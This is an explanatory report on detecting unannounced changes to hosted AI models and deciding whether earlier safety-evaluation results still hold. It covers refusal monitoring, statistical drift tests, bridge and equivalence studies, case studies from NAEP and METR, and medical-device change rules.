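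Similarly, fixed prompts can reveal changes in a hosted model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie et al., 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics and records how often they refuse. It detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages related to Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion in early September.

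The researchers noticed these changes because they tracked each category separately. If a model starts refusing half the passages in one of 52 equally sized categories, its overall refusal rate rises by only about one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise.

A company can also monitor rates in real use, such as the share of replies that its filter blocks or the share of women that a screening AI recalls. This needs no extra requests or known correct answers, but the rates also move when the users or patients change. For agents, a company can check the logs for changes in how they work. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. Anthropic's later account of the faults does not confirm every claim in the audit, but it describes similar symptoms.

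### Comparing two sets of replies

A refusal rate records only whether each reply was a refusal. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that uses the whole text. The evaluator collects several replies from the endpoint to each of 20 to 25 prompts, along with a reference set of replies to the same prompts. The reference replies can come from the evaluator's own copy of an open-weight model or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where their characters match. If replies from different sets match less often than replies from the same set, the endpoint probably differs from the reference.

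With about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as rounded weights or a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The size of the difference was only moderately related to the loss of accuracy on programming problems, so a large statistical difference doesn't necessarily mean a much worse model.

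*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of test to a hosted model's tool choices. This is closer to what a safety evaluator needs to know about an agent, since a model could keep its writing style and still begin to choose a "delete" tool more often.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some endpoints return log probabilities along with the text. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token, so 50% becomes −0.69 and 10% becomes −2.30. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers for a test that needs only one token of output per request:

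1. Send the same short prompt repeatedly. The researchers used the single letter "x". Save the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens, of which endpoints usually return between 5 and 20.
2. Average each token's log probability over an earlier period and over a later one. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens.
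4. Run a permutation test. Mix the replies from both periods, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculate the difference again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Written as a formula, the third step is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ − *ā*ᵢ⁽²⁾|

where *n* is the number of tokens and *ā*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ and *ā*ᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods. Here is an invented example with three tokens and ten replies from each period.

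| Token | Average, first period | Average, second period | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| "It" | −1.60 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| "X" | −2.30 | −2.36 | 0.06 |

The mean difference is 0.33 / 3 = 0.11. Suppose only 4 of 1,000 random divisions of the 20 replies give a difference of 0.11 or more. The p-value is then 0.4%, and the evaluator concludes that the endpoint has probably changed.

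The permutation test is necessary because batching and differences between GPUs make identical requests return slightly different numbers even when nothing has changed. A simple equality check would therefore raise a false alarm almost every time.

Chauvin and colleagues compared their method with two others on 290 altered copies of five small open models. The alterations ranged from a single step of further training to removing all the weights. The AUC here is the probability that a test on an altered model gives a larger difference than a test on an unaltered one.

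| Method | AUC | Cost per year of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its low price. The yearly cost is for one request an hour, and each comparison used ten requests from each side. At that rate, the evaluator needs several hours of replies after a change before the test can work well.

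### What 189 endpoints showed

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. In the table, tracking time is summed across all of a provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Tracking time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
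| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All providers | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

No provider confirmed any of these changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

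The count probably leaves out many small changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A difference of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The count of zero for OpenAI therefore rules out large shifts in the first token, but not small ones. One of OpenAI's endpoints, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, later returned 129 different fingerprint codes in the test by Ristea and Mavroudis. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that most new codes don't come with a large change in output.

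### When the endpoint returns only text

Only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for the endpoints that don't return them.

At temperature 0, the serving software picks the most probable token, so a small change to the model usually doesn't change the reply. The exceptions are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied, which the researchers call border inputs. For these prompts, slight noise in the arithmetic determines which token is picked, so repeated requests get different replies. If the model changes even a little, the tie breaks and the software picks the same token every time.

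To find border inputs, the evaluator sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps the ones whose replies differ. The evaluator then collects 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check needs only three new replies per prompt. The test measures how much the tokens' shares of the replies have changed, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no tokens in common). If "A" and "B" each made up half the replies before and every reply is now "A", the result is 0.5.

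In the laboratory, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, also at temperature 0, reached 0.61 for the same price and 0.88 for $67 a year. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public list of changes confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, well above the 0.86 in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes have become more frequent.

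### Too many alarms

An evaluator who tests an endpoint every hour runs 24 × 365 = 8,760 tests a year. If each test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, that makes about 88 false alarms a year. If real changes happen 0.86 times a year and the test catches all of them, only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and people will soon ignore the alarms.

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to repeat the test with new data before acting on an alarm. If the two tests are independent, a false alarm has a 1% chance of recurring, so 88 false alarms a year become about 0.9. The next hourly test usually isn't independent, because it reuses most of the same replies. An unrepresentative reference sample would also distort both tests, so the evaluator needs a second reference sample, collected in advance. Requiring two alarms also reduces sensitivity somewhat, since a test that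 catches 80% of small changes would catch only 64% of them twice in a row.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead adds up the evidence from successive tests and reports a change only when the total is high enough. One weak sign of change therefore doesn't trigger an alarm, but a series of them does. In the paper's trials, the method detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit weights at the first check after the change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

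Some endpoints vary too much for any such method to show when a particular change happened. When Leshin and colleagues monitored one open model at several hosts in November 2025, almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while the developer's own endpoint triggered none. An evaluator using an endpoint like DeepInfra's should run safety tests at several different times.

### What these tests miss

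An alarm shows that an endpoint's output has changed, but the model may not be any less safe. In December 2025, the host Parasail confirmed that one of Leshin and colleagues' alarms came from a switch to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Such a switch may have no effect on refusals.

The tests can also fail to detect a decline in safety. If a provider removes a filter that blocks questions about weapons, the reply to "x" will be the same as before. Some faults affect only part of the traffic. In 2025, Anthropic had infrastructure faults that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

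Tests on an endpoint can't detect changes to a scaffold or scorer outside it. For example, someone who sent the prompt "x" directly to Claude's models in spring 2026 would have noticed none of the three changes that made Claude Code worse.

A provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and keep its answers to them stable. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using some public prompts, so that others can repeat the check, and some private ones that change over time. If the check detects a change only on the private prompts, the provider may have adapted to the public ones. Evaluators should read their contracts before running these checks, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could discourage it.

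### What a safety control set should contain

Because of these gaps, an evaluator who relies on a safety result also needs a control set made from the safety test itself. It can be much smaller than the full test, but it should include several kinds of items.

| Items | Example from a test of dangerous requests | What they help detect |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | Requests that the system always refuses or always answers | Large failures, such as a filter that has stopped working |
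| Borderline cases | Requests that it refuses about half the time | Small shifts in behaviour |
| Unusual paths | Long inputs, other languages, tool calls, sessions resumed after a break | Faults in code that short English prompts never run |
| Stored outputs | Old replies with their scores and human labels | Changes in the scorer |

Borderline cases are useful for the same reason as border inputs. Suppose a small change raises the odds of a refusal by 65% on every request. The refusal rate rises from 50% to 62% on a borderline request, but only from 99% to 99.4% on a request the model almost always refused. Results on the borderline request vary more from run to run, so the evaluator has to repeat it, but the other request would need roughly 25 times as many runs to reveal a small shift equally clearly. For a classifier with an operating threshold, the borderline cases are the items that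 scored just above or below the threshold.

A set with so many borderline cases can show whether behaviour has changed, but not how safe the system is, because ordinary requests are mostly clearer. *RADE* (2026) proposes a suitable measure, the share of items whose outcome (such as an answer, a refusal or a request for human help) differs between two versions. This share counts switches in opposite directions, which would cancel out in an average. It doesn't detect when an answer is replaced by a more harmful one, so the evaluator has to score the content as well. Some outcomes also switch through randomness alone, so the evaluator should run the set at least twice before any change, to learn how many switches are normal. *RADE* also recommends adding fresh items at each update, since a fixed set covers only the requests people thought of at the start.

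### From an alarm to a re-test

Tests that take little compute can run every hour or day, and the control set can run weekly and after every alarm. Once a repeat test confirms an alarm, the evaluator can narrow down the cause by running the control set in three ways.

| Stored outputs, rescored | Prompts sent directly to the endpoint | Prompts sent through the product | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
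| New scores | – | – | Scorer |
| Same scores | Changed | Changed | Endpoint |
| Same scores | Same | Changed | Scaffold, tools or computing environment |

If the scorer has changed, the evaluator should rescore the saved replies from the full test before drawing conclusions about the model. In the other two cases, someone should read the items whose outcomes switched. If the model now answers more of the dangerous requests, or if more outcomes switched than normal and nobody can explain why, the evaluator should repeat the full safety test. If the outcomes look normal, the evaluator can record the alarm and continue, although normal results on the control set don't prove that the old and new systems are equivalent.

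Customers who control when they update can run the same checks beforehand. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets set safety standards. These gates work when the customer replaces a pinned snapshot or changes their own scaffold, but they can't block a change that the provider makes behind the endpoint.

The evaluator can also use the dates of the checks to identify which existing results are in doubt. If results on the control set were normal on 1 March but had shifted by 8 March, any safety scores collected between those dates may mix replies from two versions of the system. The evaluator should mark those scores as uncertain and, if the replies are timestamped, look for the point at which they begin to differ.

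## Testing whether the old result still holds

A confirmed alarm or an announced update puts an old result in doubt without showing that it is wrong. The evaluator can find out with a bridge study, which runs the same items under the old and the new conditions and measures what the change did. It has four steps:

1. Choose the equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter, before seeing any results.
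2. Run the same items under both conditions, over the same few days and in mixed order, so that a busy endpoint affects both sets of runs alike.
3. Compare the outcomes item by item. Count the items that newly fail and those that no longer fail, and work out the net change and its uncertainty.
4. Keep the old result if the change is clearly within the margin. If not, adjust the result if the shift is regular enough to correct, or withdraw it.

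As with a control set, the evaluator should run the old conditions twice to see how many outcomes switch by chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse*, a 2026 paper on detecting small losses of accuracy, points out that answers often flip even when the model hasn't changed.

If only the scorer has changed, the evaluator can score stored outputs with both versions instead. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) did this with 2,250 maths-tutoring dialogues. A judge model passed 949 dialogues that a strict matching rule had failed, and failed 67 that the rule had passed, so the pass rate was 39 percentage points higher with the judge.

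The comparison works only if the records link each item's two outcomes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the outcomes of 5,000 items under each condition but did not link them across conditions, so it could compare only averages from three runs. Logging an item number would have allowed a much stronger test.

### The reading scores that fell in 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. Between 1984 and 1986, the reading scores of 17-year-olds fell by an amount that Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, describes as too large to be credible. Nine-year-olds also did worse, while 13-year-olds did slightly better. By January 1988, according to Rothman's *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988), the puzzling scores had delayed the results by at least four months.

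NAEP's staff ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. But they had changed several parts of the test since 1984, and *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) concluded that nobody could estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

An outside panel chaired by Haertel tried to explain the drop anyway. Rothman's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988) reports that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year and asked more background questions. The panel suspected that these changes had hurt weaker readers most, because the gap between low and high scorers had widened. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued instead that the decline was real and that the move away from phonics in the early grades was one cause.

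NAEP investigated the question with new data in 1988 and reported the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). Rothman's summary, *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), says that reading had declined only slightly in 1986 and recovered by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, which Haertel says included their position in the test booklet and the influence of neighbouring questions. An AI evaluator makes the same kind of change by altering the worked examples that come before the test items, even if the items themselves stay the same.

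The report's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure", though Beaton admitted that nobody can follow this exactly. A test that never changes also goes out of date. So when NAEP changes its procedures, it usually runs the old and new versions in the same year, with a smaller sample for the old one.

In 2004 such a study found that new procedures lowered nine-year-olds' average reading score by 3 points, from 219 to 216. The drop was 7 points at the 10th percentile but only 1 point at the 90th, partly because new accommodations let more pupils with disabilities take the test. Adding 3 points to every new score would have corrected the average but left scores at both ends wrong. NAEP instead started a new trend line and published both sets of results for 2004, so readers can compare the results under the old procedures with earlier years and those under the new procedures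 with later years.

### METR's move to a new platform

In January 2026, METR announced that it had moved its evaluations from Vivaria, a platform it had built, to Inspect. It had also revised its tasks, so to isolate the effect of the platform, it compared five models on both platforms using only the original tasks. The table gives each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds about half the time.

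| Model | Vivaria, minutes (confidence interval) | Inspect, minutes (confidence interval) | Change | Paired test of task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% | Higher on Vivaria |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% | No significant difference |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% | Higher on Vivaria |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% | No significant difference |
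| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% | No significant difference |

When METR took the difference between each model's scores on the two platforms task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, even though every pair of intervals overlaps. If the platforms were equal and the five tests independent, two or more false positives would occur only about 2% of the time.

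The intervals overlap because they answer a different question. METR calculates them by repeatedly redrawing the task families, tasks and runs, so they mostly show how much the time horizon might change with another set of tasks. Both platforms used the same tasks, however. If those tasks happen to suit o3, they suit it on both platforms, and that luck cancels out in the subtraction. In symbols, for two estimates *A* and *B*:

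Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

Comparing the intervals by eye ignores the last term, which is large when the same items produce both estimates. It is misleading even with separate samples, because two 95% intervals of equal width overlap until the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.77 standard errors is enough for a significant difference at the 5% level.

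The size of the change in the headline figure is also a poor guide. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon moved by about as much as GPT-4o's, but its task scores did not differ significantly. A strong model's time horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks, so a few different outcomes on those tasks can probably change it a lot.

METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold suited them slightly better. Across models, 51 tasks had higher scores on Vivaria and 31 had higher scores on Inspect, but only three of these differences were significant.

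### Separating the platform from the new tasks

METR's revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Three models ran on all four combinations of task set and platform. The table shows their time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
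| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The middle columns show that o3's 27% gain between the first and last columns came from the new tasks, because Inspect lowered o3's figure on the old tasks and hardly changed it on the new ones. With only the first and last columns, the gain would appear to come from the move. METR likewise attributes most of the changes in its published estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

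METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had old estimates. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend.

Mixing estimates from the two series can badly mislead a reader. On the old tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was 138 minutes and Sonnet 4.5's was 122, so GPT-5 led by 13%. GPT-5's new estimate is 214 minutes, but METR published no new one for Sonnet 4.5. Comparing 214 with 122 would make GPT-5's lead look like 75%.

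These minutes are the January figures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a later correction to the curve fitting lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. METR had kept the results, so it could recalculate the horizons without rerunning any model. The paired tests use the task scores directly, so they do not depend on the curve.

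### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

METR's paired test found no significant difference for three of the five models, but this doesn't establish that the platforms are equal for those models. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. In a small or noisy study, they rarely are. If a system fails 5 of 100 items before an update and 10 of 100 different items after it, the failure rate has doubled in the sample, yet the difference is not significant. Evaluators who treat a nonsignificant result as a pass have an incentive to test as little as possible.

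An equivalence test reverses the standard null hypothesis by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the margin, then checks whether the data rule that out. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against an equally large fall. At a 5% significance level, the result passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

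A non-inferiority test checks only one direction, for example whether the failure rate has risen by 2 points or more. It suits a company that needs to know whether its product is still safe enough. A laboratory that wants to keep its scores comparable over time needs the equivalence test, because an unnoticed drop in the measured failure rate would also distort the series.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how much the choice of test matters by comparing the scores of compressed models with those of the originals, using published results for individual items. In 1,398 comparisons from an older public leaderboard, 26.5% showed a significant difference. The other 73.5% would have passed under the weak rule, but only 4.9% of all comparisons showed equivalence within 2 points. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original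 and found that none used a numerical margin set in advance.

### How many items to run

Suppose a system fails 5% of the items in a safety test, and the evaluator wants to show that an update changed this rate by less than a margin of 2 percentage points. The error level, the risk of declaring equivalence when the true difference equals the margin, is 5%. The power, the chance of declaring equivalence when there is no true difference, is 90%.

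If the old and new conditions use separate samples of items, the number needed for each condition is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the failure rate and *m* is the margin. The value of *z*₁ for a 5% error level is 1.645. With no true difference, the 10% risk of missing equivalence is divided equally between the two margins, so *z*₂ is also 1.645, and the squared sum is 10.82.

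*n* = 10.82 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 2,570

If the same items run under both conditions, the rate of disagreement, *d*, replaces the term 2*p*(1 − *p*). It is the share of items that fail under one condition and pass under the other. With a disagreement rate of 3%,

*n* = 10.82 × 0.03 / 0.02² ≈ 812

The paired study therefore needs 1,624 runs in total, compared with 5,140 for separate samples. Pairing saves runs only to the extent that the two conditions give the same outcome on the same item. If each item's two outcomes were unrelated, 9.5% of the items would disagree, and the paired study would need 2,570 items, or 5,140 runs, the same as separate samples.

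A non-inferiority test with the same power needs about 640 paired items, because *z*₂ falls to 1.282. But if the update raised the failure rate by 1 point, it takes about 2,560 paired items to show that the rise is smaller than 2 points. If a study's sample size assumes no change, its result will often be inconclusive when there is a small one.

Singh publishes tables of the number of items needed for common benchmarks, but these use the smaller *z*₂ of a one-sided test. With no true difference, the stated 80% power is about 60%, and reaching 80% would take nearly 40% more items. Singh's measured disagreement rates are still useful for planning, and they show that a hard benchmark does not necessarily need more items. Compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 4.8% of questions in GPQA and 14% in MMLU. MMLU is the easier test, but its higher disagreement rate means it would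 need almost three times as many items.

The next table shows four possible outcomes of the 812-item study.

| Items that newly fail | Items that no longer fail | Net change in failure rate (points) | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0.0 | −1.0 to +1.0 | Equivalent |
| 9 | 1 | +1.0 | +0.3 to +1.6 | Slightly worse, but equivalent |
| 20 | 12 | +1.0 | −0.2 to +2.1 | Undecided |
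| 36 | 8 | +3.4 | +2.1 to +4.8 | Worse by more than the margin |

The second and third rows have the same net change. An ordinary paired test would find a significant difference in the second row, although the change is small enough to ignore, and no significant difference in the third, although the failure rate might have risen by more than 2 points. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares puzzles in English and Korean, found results like the second row's for four models. Their scores differed significantly between languages, but by at most 4.8 points, and were equivalent within the study's margin of 10.

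An inconclusive study needs more items, and the evaluator should plan for that before starting. Widening the margin after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of setting one.

### Choosing the margin

Whether two conditions count as equivalent can depend on the margin. *MisconceptDialogue* compared 15 pairs of conditions, with 530 dialogues in each condition. Three pairs were equivalent at a margin of 5 points, and all 15 were at 10 points.

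Researchers often justify a margin by the noise in their measurements. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this was about a fifth of the spread in the scores and smaller than the usual differences between human raters. That is reasonable for translation quality, but in a safety test the evaluator should base the margin on the decision that the result supports. Suppose a company's limit is a failure rate of 8%, and it approved a system that failed 5% of the items. A margin of 2 points would allow a rise to 7%, which leaves a little room for error in the original 5%, but a margin of 5 points would allow a rise to 10%, clearly over the limit.

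A margin of 2 points also means accepting a failure rate close to 7%. The company might accept that for needless refusals but not for leaked customer records, so the two need separate margins.

Repeated updates can use up a margin unnoticed. If five updates each raise the failure rate by 1 percentage point, each may pass when compared with the previous version, even though the rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The evaluator should therefore compare each new version with the version the original decision was about. If that version is no longer available, a chain of bridge studies is the best alternative, but Haertel warns that random errors accumulate with every link.

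### When the old system is gone

A full bridge study is impossible once a provider has withdrawn the old model or a supplier has replaced the old machine. If the evaluator kept the outcome of every item, they can still run the same items on the new system and compare the results. But any difference will also include the effects of everything else that has changed since, such as the harness, the tools and the judge.

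The evaluator can check some of these separately. They can rerun an open-weight model through the current harness and compare the results with the original ones on file. If the results differ, the test itself has probably changed. They can also use the current judge to rescore old replies. When Gringras had to repeat some failed scoring, a planned check of this kind reproduced 10,683 of 10,870 earlier labels, or 98.3%. With agreement that high, the judge alone is unlikely to change the safety score by several points, unless its errors fall mostly in one group.

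It is much better to act before the old system disappears. METR ran its new tasks on GPT-4-32k and o1-preview while both models were still available. It had to run them on Vivaria, so the results connect the old and new tasks but not the two platforms. An evaluator who learns that a system will be withdrawn should spend the remaining time running the items that a later comparison will need, especially borderline ones.

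If there are no item-level records and the old system cannot run, the old result can stand as a record of how that system performed on the date of the test, but nobody should cite it as evidence about the current system.

### When failures are too rare to count

The bank's assistant in the earlier example revealed another customer's details in 1 of 500 attempts. A single failure is consistent with a true rate from about 0.005% to 1.1%, so even the old result was imprecise. A margin of 2 percentage points would be far too wide here, because it would allow the rate to rise to 11 times the measured value.

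For rare failures, it is better to test whether the new rate is below a fixed limit. If *n* independent attempts produce no failures, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The bank would need 300 attempts without a failure to show a rate below 1%, and 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.2%, the bank would need about 6,500 attempts to show that the rate is below 0.4%, with a 5% error level and 90% power.

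When that is impractical, the evaluator can count a more common event that usually precedes the failure. The bank could count how often the assistant opens the wrong customer's record, even if it reveals nothing from it. The bank could also use stronger attacks that succeed perhaps 20% of the time. Both approaches can detect small shifts with far fewer attempts, but they assume that the failure still happens in the same way. A new tool that sends records directly to the caller could leak data without the assistant ever opening the wrong record. So a change that creates a new route to harm needs new test items, even if the old ones give the same results as before.

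### Several changes or several models

When several components have changed, the evaluator should first compare the whole old set-up with the whole new one. If the results are equivalent for every group the claim covers, the evaluator usually doesn't need to find out what each change did. If they aren't, the evaluator can look for the cause by restoring the old components one at a time.

Testing components one at a time can miss effects that occur only in combination. METR's comparison avoids this by testing all four combinations of old and new versions of two components, but five components would have 32. Testing the two or three most likely causes together is a practical compromise. These comparisons also require someone to keep the old components working, which NAEP's staff could not do for a test that children had already taken.

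Each model needs its own comparison because the same change can raise one model's score and lower another's, as with map-reduce. METR's platform move had a measurable effect on two models and no measurable effect on three others. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes preliminary runs in which Opus 4.5 did better with the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. A correction estimated on one model therefore can't be applied to another without testing it on that model.

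Separate comparisons also need more items. If each study has 90% power, the chance that all five models pass is about 59% even when nothing has changed (0.9⁵, if the studies are independent). If the claim requires all five to pass, the evaluator can plan for about 98% power in each study, or make the claim only for the models that pass.

### What to do with the old result

| What the evaluator finds | Decision | What to do next |
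|---|---|---|
| The difference is within the margin for every model and group that the claim covers, and the change opens no new route to harm | Reuse | Cite the old result together with the bridge study, its margin and its date |
| The scores have shifted, but the system still separates harmful from harmless cases as well as before | New threshold | Reset the threshold using cases with known outcomes, as the Aberdeen researchers did, then check both error rates on other cases |
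| The change can affect only an identifiable part of the test, such as one tool, one language or the scorer, and control items elsewhere give the same results | Partial rerun | Rerun the affected items, or rescore all the stored outputs if only the scorer changed |
| The difference may exceed the margin, the cause affects the whole test, or the change opens a new route to harm | Full rerun | Replace the old result, add items for any new risk and start a new series of scores |
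| The old result came from a faulty test, or nothing connects it to the system now in use | Withdrawal | Stop using the result as evidence about the current system, tell the people who rely on it and review the decisions it supported |

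## Deciding when re-evaluation is required

Running a bridge study after every change isn't feasible. A hospital may update several scanners in a month and an AI company may edit its system prompt every week, so someone has to decide beforehand which changes require a test. Regulators and professional bodies have written some rules for this. How well a rule protects people who rely on an old result depends on which changes trigger it, who has to notice them, what test it requires, and whether it covers third-party changes.

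### Approval in advance from the FDA

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan spares it some of these applications. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the FDA reviews them together with the device, and the manufacturer can then carry them out without asking again. The FDA set out its recommendations for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's reissue of August 2025 is the current version. A plan has three parts:

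- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

The protocol works much like a bridge study. The manufacturer compares the changed device with both the original and the most recent version, so a series of small losses can't add up unnoticed. If the device fails its test because of the planned change, the manufacturer drops the change. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action.

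A plan can cover new scanners. The 2024 text lists "different makes, models, or versions of a data/imaging acquisition system" among suitable changes. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 version, still includes wider compatibility with inputs. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, an AI checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The manufacturer needs no new application to add X-ray machines because it shows that the AI performs equally well on them, as the plan required. In another, the maker of a skin-lesion AI may add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but has to apply again to add a thermographic camera, which the plan did not mention.

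All of this concerns what the AI's manufacturer may do. The hospital or the scanner's supplier installs scanner updates, and the AI manufacturer's plan doesn't require either of them to warn the manufacturer or to delay an update until the AI has passed a test. In a case like Aberdeen's, a plan could have shortened the wait for new thresholds, but it would have revealed the need for them only if the manufacturer's own monitoring had detected the rise in recalls. The FDA's matching guidance for devices in general, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), was still a draft in May 2026.

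### What a radiology department has to watch

The Royal College of Radiologists published the final version of *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* in March 2026, after a consultation. The guidance is written from the hospital's perspective and advises British radiology departments to be "particularly vigilant" after changes to the AI model, system updates, and the arrival of new scanners or image-processing software. This advice applies no matter who makes the change, so it covers changes by third parties.

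The College wants each department to name one person responsible for monitoring. The department should audit the AI against pathology results or patients' outcomes where it can, track how often the AI and the radiologists disagree, and compare results across scanners. The department sets the frequency, sample size and alarm levels itself. As an example, the College suggests that a rise in disagreements about collapsed lungs from 3% to 8% over two audits could prompt a review of the cases and closer monitoring. That rise could easily be chance if each audit covered 100 cases (3 disagreements, then 8), but would be very unlikely to be chance if each covered 400 (12, then 32).

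"Vigilant" is a weak trigger, though, because the College doesn't tell departments to test the AI before they use it on images from an updated scanner, or within a fixed time afterwards. The inventory that UK law has required since October 2024 won't help much either. It must list each program that helps interpret X-ray and other radiation-based images, with its current version and year of installation, but it doesn't have to include the scanner's own software. The year alone is also too imprecise to match a jump in recalls with an update.

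The guidance uses Aberdeen as a case study but gets some details wrong. It describes an AI in clinical use whose recall rate tripled to nearly 50% after the update. The researchers ran the AI on stored images, and the nearly 50% figure appears to be the rate at the manufacturer's original threshold, before anyone had noticed the update. The consultation draft correctly described the evaluation as retrospective.

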